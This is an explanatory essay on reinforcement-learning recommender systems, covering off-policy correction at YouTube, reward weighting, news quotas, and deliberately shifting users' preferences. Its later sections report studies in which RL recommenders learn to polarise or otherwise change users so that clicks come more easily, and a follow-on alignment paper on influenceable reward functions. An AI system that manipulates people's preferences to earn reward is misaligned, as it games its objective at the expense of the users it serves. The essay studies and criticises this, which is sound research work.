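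Facebook's engineers built a check of this kind into Horizon, a platform for training RL systems. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that Horizon tests whether any feature of the state both responds to the system's actions and helps predict the reward. If no feature does both, a simpler method is enough. Facebook used Horizon to decide which notifications to send, with a reward that counted people's later activity and interactions and subtracted a penalty for each notification. Horizon stores these metrics separately and adds them up only at training time, using weights that engineers supply. The engineers can therefore use the same records to retrain a system toward a different goal, as long as the records include a metric for that goal.

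### Learning from another system's choices

YouTube's best-known RL system had to choose among millions of videos. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly. The policy gives every video a probability. For each recorded choice, training changes the model's adjustable numbers, θ, in the direction

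R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of showing video a to a user in state s, and ∇ log π is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. R is the discounted reward that followed, which YouTube added up over 4 to 10 hours. Videos that led to a lot of reward therefore become more likely to be shown. A video that the user didn't click gets no reward.

The method assumes that the records come from the policy being trained. YouTube's records came from a mixture of older and parallel recommenders, which showed some videos far more often than others. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with ten imaginary items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on. The old system shows the worst items most often, from 18% of the time for item 1 down to 2% for item 10. Without correction, the trained policy shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied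 by its old frequency. It shows items 5 and 6 13.6% of the time each, and the best item only 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst.

The remedy, called off-policy correction, multiplies each update by π(a | s)/β(a | s), where π is the new policy's probability of showing the item and β is the old system's. If the old system showed a local report 1% of the time and the new policy would show it 5% of the time, each record of someone reading it counts five times as much. In the ten-item example, the corrected policy learns to pick item 10 every time.

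Large ratios make training unstable, because a few lucky records can dominate it. YouTube capped the ratios at about 20, and when engineers raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. But a cap also slows a change of goal. If the old system showed a report once in 1,000 times and the new policy would show it once in ten, each record should count 100 times, but the cap limits it to 20. As Rawat points out, reweighting also cannot recover the outcome of showing something the old system never showed.

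A platform that has rarely shown local news would therefore need to show some as an experiment to learn what happens. YouTube did something similar with 5% of its users, showing them a partly random selection from the videos its model already scored highly. Training on their responses raised viewing time by 0.07%.

The correction is also incomplete because it adjusts for the choice of one item but not for the different choices a new policy would make afterwards. Chen and colleagues accepted this error to make training steadier. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, keep the ratios for several later steps too. Their system recommends music, and its reward counts one "like" as much as ten songs played to the end. Its estimated reward per session was higher than that of models trained to predict the next song, but the estimates came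 from old records and a model of listeners' reactions, not from listeners trying the recommendations.

YouTube also had to choose a whole page of videos, so it needed a different update. If the system draws K videos independently, and a video has probability π of being picked on each draw, its chance of appearing at least once is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With YouTube's setting of K = 16, a promising video with a probability of 1% gets an update 13.8 times as large. A video already at 30% has a 99.7% chance of appearing, so its update is multiplied by only 0.08, which leaves room for the second- and third-best videos.

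The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's most-nominated videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but viewing time did not change detectably. Adding the whole-page correction then raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.

The 0.85% is the difference between two versions of REINFORCE, so it doesn't measure how much RL gained over a conventional system. The model was only one of many that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked them. Rawat notes that no test isolated the benefit of planning ahead and that the paper reports no safeguards for quality, safety or diversity. Chen and colleagues described their aim as long-term satisfaction and took the rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment. But they also counted the next change as an improvement, although people watched slightly fewer videos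 but spent longer watching. Without a measure of satisfaction separate from viewing, it is hard to say whether either change made people happier.

### Ranking for later satisfaction

A later YouTube system, described in *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), uses RL for the final ranking. YouTube had previously used a formula, tuned by automated search, to combine predictions of clicks and viewing time. The new system starts from the same predictions but trains small neural networks to estimate how much each video adds to the user's satisfaction over time. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

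The comparison is with a user who leaves the list without clicking. Such a user may come back through search or the home page, so leaving also has some value. The lift of a video is the later reward if the user clicks it minus the later reward if they leave. The model assumes that a user goes down the list and, at each video, clicks, leaves or moves on. Under this assumption, the best order sorts the videos by

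chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

Suppose video A has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of making the user leave and a lift of 1. Video B has a 30% chance of a click, a 30% chance of making the user leave and a lift of 1.4. A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7, so A goes first. Multiplying only the click chance by the lift would give A 0.20 and B 0.42, putting B first. That order would have a lower expected lift, 0.50 instead of 0.515, because too many users would leave at B before they reached A.

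YouTube's first version used the simpler product and still raised its satisfaction measure by 0.21% over the old formula (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Switching to the full expression added 0.66%. These tests ran for about a week, too short to capture changes in behaviour that take months.

In another test, Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero. The satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A recommender with a news goal could fail in the same way if its reward counted only articles read in the feed, and the feed drew people away from newspapers' own sites.

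The system as a whole solves a problem of the form

maximise J₁(π) subject to J₂(π) ≥ β₂, …, Jₘ(π) ≥ βₘ

Each J is the expected long-run total of one kind of reward under policy π, and each β is a minimum that the total must reach. J₁ is users' satisfaction with what they watch. Wu and colleagues do not name the other objectives. A platform could make a social goal the main reward, or keep its existing main reward and set a minimum for the social goal.

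In practice, YouTube's system controls the floors indirectly. It computes a weighted sum of the rewards and adjusts the weights until the sum has at least a chosen correlation with each secondary reward. With the older, fixed weights, one change to the model's design shifted a secondary objective by 13.15%. With the adjusted weights, the same kind of change shifted it by 1.46%.

However, a correlation does not guarantee any particular amount of news, and the calculation counts a secondary reward only if the user clicks the video. If YouTube added news as a secondary reward, celebrity gossip might meet the requirement more easily than a report on the council's budget.

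### What companies have rewarded

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, uses RL to choose the weights in its ranking score. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a short-video system that picks new weights for each user at each step. Tencent no longer has to decide by hand how much a predicted like should count in the ranking, but it still has to decide how much each behaviour should count in the reward, which is a weighted sum of viewing, likes, shares and comments. It set the reward's weights by studying how each behaviour related to the time people later spent in the app. After deployment, time in the app rose by 2.55% and the rate of positive interactions by 9.65%.

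Newer work often rewards satisfaction but still infers it largely from behaviour. *SaFRO* (2026) trains a model of satisfaction for short-video search, giving more weight to examples where the user went on to click and watch more. A search earns no reward if the user has to reword it, which is a sensible sign of failure. Kuaishou's questionnaires come closer to asking people directly.

RL is also less common in live recommenders than these cases might suggest. Writing from Google, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) said in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most recommenders of practical importance still optimised each recommendation in isolation. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, called RL recommenders "largely experimental". That understates the deployments at YouTube and Tencent. But according to Matveev and colleagues, two deployed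 systems labelled as RL, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with another model's scores rather than optimise long-term reward.

A system at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, comes closer to promoting a chosen class of items. Rawat describes how it gave new products, which had little sales history, an extra score based on their estimated value over their early life. In a week-long test in 2021, page views of these products rose by 8.67% and their sales by 18.03%. A platform could try the same approach with local reporting, but it would need another measure to use in place of sales.

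### The price of a floor on news

Suppose a feed has four slots, and in each slot the best news item has lower predicted satisfaction than the best item of any other kind. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. With no minimum share of news, the feed shows no news. To reach a given share with the smallest loss of predicted satisfaction, the system switches the slots with the smallest gaps to news first.

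| Floor on news | Gaps of the slots that switch | Total cost | Bonus that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 100% | All four | 0.75 | Above 0.40 |

The last column shows the trade-off the floor makes between satisfaction and news. Adding any bonus between 0.10 and 0.20 to the score of every news item would switch the same two slots as a 50% floor. Editors who choose that floor are acting as if a news item were worth at least 0.10 of satisfaction, because they accept the second switch, and no more than 0.20, because they decline the third. They may never have thought of it that way. Boutilier and colleagues see this as an advantage of writing down a main objective with constraints, because designers then have to state trade-offs they would otherwise leave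 to chance.

A bonus and a floor have different effects when the predictions change. If a new model doubles all the gaps, a fixed bonus of 0.15 switches only one slot to news, and the share of news drops to 25%. The 50% floor still requires two news slots, but the loss in predicted score doubles to 0.30. A fixed bonus limits how much predicted score the system will give up for each news item but lets the amount of news vary, while a floor guarantees a minimum amount of news but lets the loss vary. YouTube chose something closer to a floor because its engineers wanted stable results when they changed the model.

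The floor's effect also depends on whether it applies to each visit or to a longer period. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness requirements work better as goals to meet over time than as hard limits at every step, and the same reasoning could apply to news. Suppose a second visit has smaller gaps, of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. If half the slots on each visit must hold news, the total loss is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. If four of the eight slots across both visits must hold news, the loss falls to 0.14, because the system can show one news item on the first visit and three on the second.

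That may be sensible if one person makes all the visits. If different people make them, the same rule gives three news items to the person who minds them less and one to the other. A minimum meant to inform everyone would therefore have to apply to each user.

None of this needs RL if today's choices affect only today's satisfaction. But if each news item also builds a habit worth 0.12 in later satisfaction, after discounting, two slots switch to news even without a floor, because 0.12 is more than the gaps of 0.05 and 0.10. If each news item instead puts people off and reduces later satisfaction by 0.12, the 50% floor lowers total satisfaction by 0.39, counting later losses. A system that plans ahead might therefore show more or less news than one that doesn't, depending on how people react to it.

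### When a long horizon favours better content

Advocates of RL often hope that a system rewarded for long-term engagement will learn to stop recommending clickbait, because clickbait eventually drives people away. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) provides a simple model in which this can happen. A recommender chooses between "Choc", which is immediately appealing but lowers the user's satisfaction with the service, and "Kale", which is less appealing but raises it.

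The model keeps a running total of past exposure, p. At each step, the old total shrinks by a factor β, and then a Kale item adds 1 or a Choc item subtracts 1. Repeating one choice for ever takes p to 1/(1 − β) for Kale or −1/(1 − β) for Choc. Satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and follows an S-shaped curve:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp))

where τ sets how strongly exposure affects satisfaction. Expected engagement is s × μ, and μ is higher for Choc than for Kale.

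With β = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and μ = 5 for Choc, a user who always gets Choc ends up with p = −10 and satisfaction of 0.269, so each item earns 5 × 0.269 = 1.34. A user who always gets Kale ends up with p = 10 and satisfaction of 0.731. Always showing Kale therefore earns more in the long run if Kale's μ is above 1.34/0.731, or about 1.84, which is little more than a third of Choc's appeal.

For other values, the threshold is Choc's μ multiplied by e^(−τ/(1 − β)):

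| Strength of feedback (τ) | Kale's μ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 4.09 |
| 0.05 | 3.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |

Without feedback, Kale would have to be more appealing than Choc from the start, and looking further ahead would make no difference. A long horizon helps better content only if people's satisfaction responds strongly enough to quality.

The system also has to give enough weight to later rewards. Suppose Kale's μ is 3, τ is 0.1, and the user starts with no exposure. Choc earns a higher reward on each of the first seven recommendations, and Kale's total doesn't overtake Choc's until the eighteenth. If the only options are always recommending Choc and always recommending Kale, the better choice is Choc with a discount factor of 0.9 and Kale with 0.99.

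A recommender can also mix Kale and Choc. If Kale's μ is 2, which is above the threshold, always showing Kale yields average engagement of 1.46 per item in the long run. Showing Kale at random 60% of the time, and Choc the rest, yields about 1.76. Mladenov and colleagues found that the best policy in their version of the model recommends Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc once it is high enough. A system that maximises engagement thus raises satisfaction partly so that it can show Choc later. A designer who valued Kale for its own sake would still need to set a minimum share of Kale or add a separate reward for it.

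In this model, Kale is whatever makes people more satisfied with the service, which need not be good for society. A comforting falsehood could count as Kale, and an accurate report about a rise in local cancer cases could leave readers less inclined to return. Sustained exposure may also change what people want, which would make their later satisfaction a less independent test of what the system showed them.

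### Small effects and long delays

Even when Kale would win, a system may be unable to learn this. Mladenov and colleagues cite studies in which changing the quality and number of adverts, or the variety of YouTube's recommendations, gradually altered users' behaviour over long periods. They estimate that a policy's influence on a user can last 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

At that scale, a single item has little effect on the exposure total. Setting β to 0.9999 gives the model a memory of roughly 10,000 recommendations, so the total can lie anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000, and one item moves it by about 1. The discount factor γ must also be very close to one. With γ = 0.9, which Matveev and colleagues use for music sessions, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of only 0.005, whereas with γ = 0.9999 a reward 10,000 steps away has a weight of 0.37.

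Random variation can hide such small effects. Suppose one extra Kale item raises later engagement by 0.01, and later engagement has a standard deviation of 1 across users. A conventional experiment would need about 157,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need far fewer to detect the immediate advantage of Choc.

More data would not solve the whole problem, because the system can't observe satisfaction directly. It has to infer satisfaction from clicks and viewing, which also depend on the item and on chance, so two users with similar recent histories may have quite different levels of satisfaction. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to satisfaction and trained a simple RL system ten times, the estimated values of Choc and Kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction. The resulting policies were extremely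 poor.

Their solution, advantage amplification, makes the system stick with each choice for a while. If it shows ten Kale items in a row, their combined effect in the previous example might be 0.1 instead of 0.01. With the same variation between users, about 1,600 users per group would then be enough. The system can no longer switch quickly, which matters little if satisfaction changes slowly. It would matter more for a news app, which may need to interrupt a run of science features to report an earthquake. A softer version penalises the system each time it switches. Both versions worked in tests with simulated users.

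Another option is to predict the distant outcome from something that happens sooner. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a way to do this for podcasts, albums and playlists. It assumes that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction mainly by helping people form lasting listening habits. One model predicts whether a user will try a show, and another forecasts how strong the resulting habit will be. This makes the problem much easier, but the forecast is another proxy, and it would undervalue a single programme that taught someone how to recognise a stroke.

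### A reward for cheerful news

Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small RL system around one standard, the emotional tone of the news. They scored BBC News summaries with four standard word-based tools and trained a model to combine the scores into probabilities that a story was negative, neutral or positive. The system used these probabilities as its state and, at each step, could recommend a negative, neutral or positive story.

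The system used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every combination of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The rewards came from a simulator, because there were no records of real readers, and Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo call them a "placeholder training reward". The final estimates were:

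| State | Recommend negative | Recommend neutral | Recommend positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 8.74890 | 8.73085 | 8.74167 |
| Neutral | 8.60361 | 8.63494 | 8.63503 |
| Positive | 12.50997 | 12.49549 | 12.53245 |

Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo conclude that the system learned to recommend positive stories in every state, but their table supports this for only two of the three states. In the negative state, negative stories have the highest value, and the system recommended a negative story in both negative examples they list. In the neutral state, positive stories have the highest value by only 0.00009.

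They also cite the much larger values in the positive state as a sign that the system favours positive news. But those values are high whichever story it recommends next. Its choice depends on the differences within a row, which are all below 0.04.

They suggest that the preference may reflect a human tendency toward uplifting news. No humans took part in the experiment, so it cannot show that. Any preference the system has for cheerful stories came from the simulated rewards, and a simulator that gave higher rewards for grim stories could have produced the opposite preference. RL can find a policy that earns a higher reward, but it cannot determine whether something else should have been rewarded. The first stories listed in the BBC data are from March 2022 and include reports on the war in Ukraine, which a policy of recommending only positive news would have left out.

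## Changing what users want

A news app can get a football fan to read more about local politics in two ways. It can put a report on the council's budget near the top of his feed and let him decide whether to read it. Or it can choose the items it shows him over several weeks so that he comes to want to read about the council. Bonuses and floors on news do the first, although any feed may alter people's tastes as a side effect. Researchers call the second proactive recommendation, which means choosing a sequence of items to move a user's interests toward a set target. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by the items a system shows.

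A preference shift also makes success harder to judge. If the app spent a month making the fan more likely to click on the budget report, his click is partly evidence that the app changed his preferences.

### Leading a user along a path

In *Influential Recommender System*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) proposed recommending a chain of items, which they call an influence path, that leads from a user's history to a target item. In their example, a film service wants to interest Eric, who has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, in the romance *The Notebook*. Recommending it straight away would probably fail. But another viewer went on from *The Matrix* to three James Cameron films, *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*. Eric might follow the same route to *Avatar*, which includes a love story, and then accept Cameron's *Titanic*, which is close to *The Notebook*.

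A neural network learns such routes from viewing records. During training, it receives the last item of a real sequence and learns to predict the items that led to it. It can then generate a path to a new target. For a viewer who had last watched the action film *Bulletproof*, with the comedy *Mille bolle blu* as the target, the path consisted of six more action films, then *Space Jam*, which is both an adventure and a comedy, then three comedies and the target.

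The network also learns an "impressionability" factor for each user, which measures how readily that person accepts outside influence. The higher the factor, the more directly the path heads for the target. Adding it raised the share of paths that reached the target within 20 steps from 23.2% to 25.9% for films and from 11.8% to 14.2% for music.

"Reached" means only that the target appeared in the path, because Zhu and colleagues assumed that users accept whatever the system shows them. To estimate whether people would like the items, they trained a second recommender to stand in for users. When they tested it against real histories, its top 20 predictions included the film a person watched next 26% of the time, compared with 5% for music.

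Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, allow for users who decline. Their method picks one item, sees how the user responds and then recalculates. It represents the user, each item and the target as lists of numbers, written u, x and t. The user's interest in the target is u·t, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The method assumes that a user who accepts an item moves part of the way toward it:

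new u = ku + (1 − k)x

Here k is the share of the old position that the user keeps. Interest in the target therefore changes by

movement = (1 − k)(x − u)·t

and the system recommends the item with the highest

score = chance of interaction × movement

An item's score is the expected gain in the user's interest in the target. An item expected to reduce that interest has a negative score, however popular it is.

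Suppose the first number measures interest in football and the second measures interest in local politics. The fan starts at (1, 0), the target is (0, 1) and k is 0.8. The chances of reading are invented.

| Item | Position | Chance of reading | Movement if read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Who is paying for the new stadium | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.054 |
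| Council budget report | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

The budget report would move the fan furthest, but he would almost certainly ignore it, so the system picks the stadium article. After five articles like it, he is at about (0.87, 0.40). Another stadium article would move him by only 0.04, while the budget report would move him by 0.12. If his chance of reading the budget report has risen to 0.20 and his chance of reading the stadium article is 0.50, the budget report scores 0.024 and the stadium article 0.020, so the system switches to the budget report.

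Bi and colleagues tested the method on about 6,000 simulated users over 20 rounds, with 50 randomly chosen targets. Average interest in the target rose by 0.265, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but barely changed under an ordinary recommender. The share of recommendations that users accepted fell from 56% to 40%. A cruder method, which gave extra weight to items resembling the target, raised interest by 0.208, and users accepted 38% of its recommendations.

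The simulated users could get bored with a category or an item. Otherwise, they moved 20% of the way toward every item they accepted, which is the same kind of movement the score assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method works well on people who change as its designers expect. It can't show whether real people change that way, or what they would do if they noticed how the feed was changing them.

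### Where the targets come from

The formula works for any target. Zhu and colleagues chose targets at random for their tests, but the uses they describe are largely commercial, such as promoting new arrivals. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs customers to like jazz.

Hou and colleagues use reinforcement learning to plan the whole path. Their reward combines the rise in the target's predicted appeal with the average chance that the user accepts each step. At first, training soon produced nearly identical paths of the maximum length, ten items, for every user. Each extra step added a little reward on average, so making paths longer was the fastest way to raise the total. They got training to work by subtracting the average reward from each step. For example, if a step adds 0.1 on average,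 ten poorly chosen steps total 1.0, while three well-chosen ones might total 0.6. After the subtraction, the ten steps total 0 and the three total 0.3.

*Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also sets the targets itself. It aims to give less popular items a fairer share of attention by gradually teaching users to like them. One part of the system generates a target every few steps, and another picks items that lead toward it. The first part receives a higher reward when users respond well and when the items are obscure. The bonus for obscurity is −log(share of users who liked the item), which is 4.6 for an item that 1% of users liked and 0.7 for one that half of them liked. The designers choose the reward but don't decide where any particular user ends up. Xia and colleagues remark that most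 earlier work doesn't clearly explain how targets are chosen.

A system can also steer a user without changing that user's own recommendations. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (Pan, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that shows the target item to the user's friends, so that their interest spreads to the user. The method estimates how much each friend's influence would help, and subtracts a penalty for making the friends' own recommendations worse.

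All five methods have results only from simulated responses, though most of the simulations start from real viewing or rating records.

### Changing users to earn more clicks

Nobody has to set a target for a system to benefit from changing people. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine RL recommenders whose only goal is engagement. They draw a causal diagram in which arrows run from each recommendation to its possible effects. One route to reward is the intended one:

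recommendation → click → reward

Another passes through the user's interests, which the system does not observe directly:

recommendation → changed interests → later click → later reward

Engineers can't easily remove the second route. The system needs records of past clicks to learn, and those clicks depend partly on interests that earlier recommendations may have changed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to describe a reinforcement-learning recommender changing users' preferences because the change makes later reward easier to get. In their definition, tampering is learnable if the system can influence users' interests and would gain reward by doing so. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition depends on why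 the system changes preferences and leaves open whether the change is bad, so it also covers a recommender that shows someone a beginner's guide to astronomy because doing so will create a keen reader of astronomy.

Their simulation has one recommender, three political sources (left, centre and right) and 30 recommendations per user. There are five types of user:

| User | Chance of clicking left | Centre | Right |
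|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When left-wing or right-wing users see a post from the other side, the chance that they will later click on posts from their own side goes up, to a maximum of 0.75.

Suppose each opposing post raises that chance by a tenth. Seven right-wing posts raise it from 0.40 to the maximum for a strong-left user and get about 0.7 clicks. The remaining 23 left-wing posts get about 17.3, for a total of 18. Showing this user only left-wing posts from the start gets 12 clicks.

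The recommender used Q-learning and found a strategy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified the user's side. It then showed mostly posts from the opposite side in the second quarter and mostly posts from the user's own side in the second half. It did the same with types of user that were not in its training, but not with centrists, whom the simulation's rule did not allow it to polarise.

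The strategy was not much better than a simple alternative, which picked sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the harmful policy even though a safer one earned similar reward. But the alternative probably gained something from polarisation too, since about a third of its random posts came from the opposing side.

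All of this depends on the simulation's rule that opposing posts polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans base it on work by the sociologist Christopher Bail, including a 2018 field experiment that paid American Twitter users to follow an account sharing views from the other party. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats became slightly more liberal, but by too little to rule out chance. This is weak support for a simulation that applies the rule equally to both sides. The Bosnian study in which people's attitudes to other ethnic groups worsened after they left social media also suggests that contact can help. If opposing posts made people more moderate, the same recommender could not use them to polarise anyone, though it might increase its reward by changing users in some other way.

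### What happened with real people

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how far users' behaviour can depart from a plan. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to encourage users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group. It compared this group with everyone else in the experiment.

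Late-night use in the chosen group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. It had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, so it collected few responses that could correct the mistake. The campaign produced those responses. The system learned from them that the celebrities were appealing and went on to recommend more celebrity content, but nothing led it to pick up the advice about sleep.

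On this account, the experiment revealed tastes that people already had. But a viewer who had always liked celebrities and one who came to like them during the campaign would behave similarly, so behaviour alone can't fully distinguish them. Luo and colleagues think the tastes already existed, partly because the effects differed according to how much of this content people had seen before. In either case, a platform that promotes science through jokes or local news through famous presenters could end up with a feed full of jokes and famous presenters. It would also need to keep measuring the effects after the promotion ended.

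In the laboratory, a recommender can change how much people say they like something just by making a prediction. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which people listened to music after a system had predicted whether they would like it. The predictions' effect on ratings depended on how much people trusted the system, and a prediction of dislike lowered ratings more when trust was high. Participants rated each song just after hearing it, so the study does not show a lasting change in taste. It does suggest that a recommender has more influence over people if it has served their tastes well in the past.

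### Penalising unwanted change

One remedy is to make preference shifts costly to the system that causes them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose judging every item a user chooses by three sets of preferences: those the user has now, those the user began with, and those the user would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random. The system maximises

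value now + a × value by initial preferences + b × value by random-feed preferences

where a and b set the strength of the penalties. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight in their tests.

Suppose a month of recommendations has turned a sports fan into a keen viewer of political outrage. He now values a clip of an argument at 0.9 and a match report at 0.3. Before that month he would have valued them at 0.2 and 0.8, and if the month's items had been chosen at random, he would now value them at 0.3 and 0.7. A system that counts only his present preferences shows the argument. A system that adds all three valuations scores the argument at 1.4 and the match report at 1.8, so it shows the report. The second system therefore gains less from changing his preferences.

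To use this before launch, a company has to predict how people would change under a recommender they have never used. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what past systems offered and what users picked. The model infers a user's preferences at each step and can then simulate how those preferences would change under a different system. The method depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and that assumption may be wrong.

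The average totals per simulated user were:

| Recommender | Value by present preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Unpenalised RL led users to like what it showed them, but they would have found it worthless before their preferences changed. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. They also designed the simulation so that manipulating users could increase RL's reward. Its users drift toward whatever preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, and some preferences make them more predictable and so easier to serve.

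The hardest part of penalising a recommender for changing users' preferences is choosing a baseline. If the baseline is users' initial preferences, the penalty discourages every change, including the kind a good teacher would hope for. That baseline also depends on when measurement starts. Someone who has used engagement-driven feeds for ten years starts with tastes that those feeds helped to form, and the penalty would protect those tastes.

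The random feed is meant to approximate how people would change without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use a person who could see and consider everything available, but no such person exists. A random feed is also biased, because it reflects whatever people upload. If half the uploads are gambling adverts, the "natural" change includes becoming more familiar with gambling. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both baselines also penalise good changes that no one thought to list as safe.

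Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest a separate model for each group with a stake in the feed. The model representing users would account for only immediate engagement, while RL models would represent creators or society. This removes one incentive to change users but may add others. An RL model rewarded when people read a publisher's articles would also earn reward by making them want to read that publisher.

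### Which self to satisfy

A follow-up, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), addresses what a system should aim for if the people it serves can change. It extends the usual decision process by giving a person a different reward function in each state of mind, so the same event can be good according to one function and bad according to another.

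Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 by his preferences at the time, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. The total is 0 after two and 100 after three, and keeps rising. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They argue that RL recommenders trained on clicks come closest to this objective.

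A system that plans only one step ahead won't try to change what Bob wants, because the first step lowers its reward, but it still gains from showing clickbait. A longer horizon can remove that incentive, as with Choc and Kale, but it can also make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, so no single horizon is safe in every case.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each moment | Main weakness |
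|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at that moment | Can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those held at the end | Any change counts as a success if the person ends up approving |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can lock people into old views |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained | Those of the moment, provided that preferences follow their natural course | May leave the system unable to do anything |
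| Myopic | Those of the moment, one step at a time | Clickbait still pays |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unanimous | All of them, each compared with having no system | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

Even following a user's initial preferences doesn't always protect them against influence. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though it made him miserable.

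Bob's case seems easy to judge because we distrust conspiracy theories. Suppose instead that he dislikes novels, and that reading one would make him always want another. All the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right objective. Someone also has to judge what the change is and how it came about.

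### Guidance or manipulation

A recommender that uses the score to lead a football fan to local politics could use it just as well to lead him to online betting, by showing him articles about odds. If guidance and manipulation can't be told apart mathematically, the difference has to lie in where the system steers the person, whether the person agreed to it, or how the system does it.

Consent is the clearest defence of changing what users want. If the fan asks the app to get him interested in local politics by the next election, the app is helping him make a change he chose, as a language course or a running app does. Ticking a box that permits "personalised content" is not the same, because he has not agreed to any particular change. He should also be able to stop the process. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse all her future requests for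 unhealthy food and later asks it for a takeaway. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. A request to stop a feed from steering a user's interests is easier to settle, because honouring it ends the influence and leaves the user free to ask for it again.

Consent is harder to obtain when a system influences a user through his friends. In Pan and colleagues' method, the fan might agree to become interested in politics, but his friends would also have to agree to pass on the message. He would probably take a friend's enthusiasm as a sign of what that friend likes, without knowing that the platform had arranged it.

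A related test is whether the method would still work if it were explained to users. A teacher can say "I'm starting you on short stories so that you'll be ready for the novel" without spoiling the plan. Zhu and colleagues want smooth paths because abrupt recommendations may upset users, and a system could label a smooth path with where it leads. If a path works only when users don't notice it, they have no chance to object.

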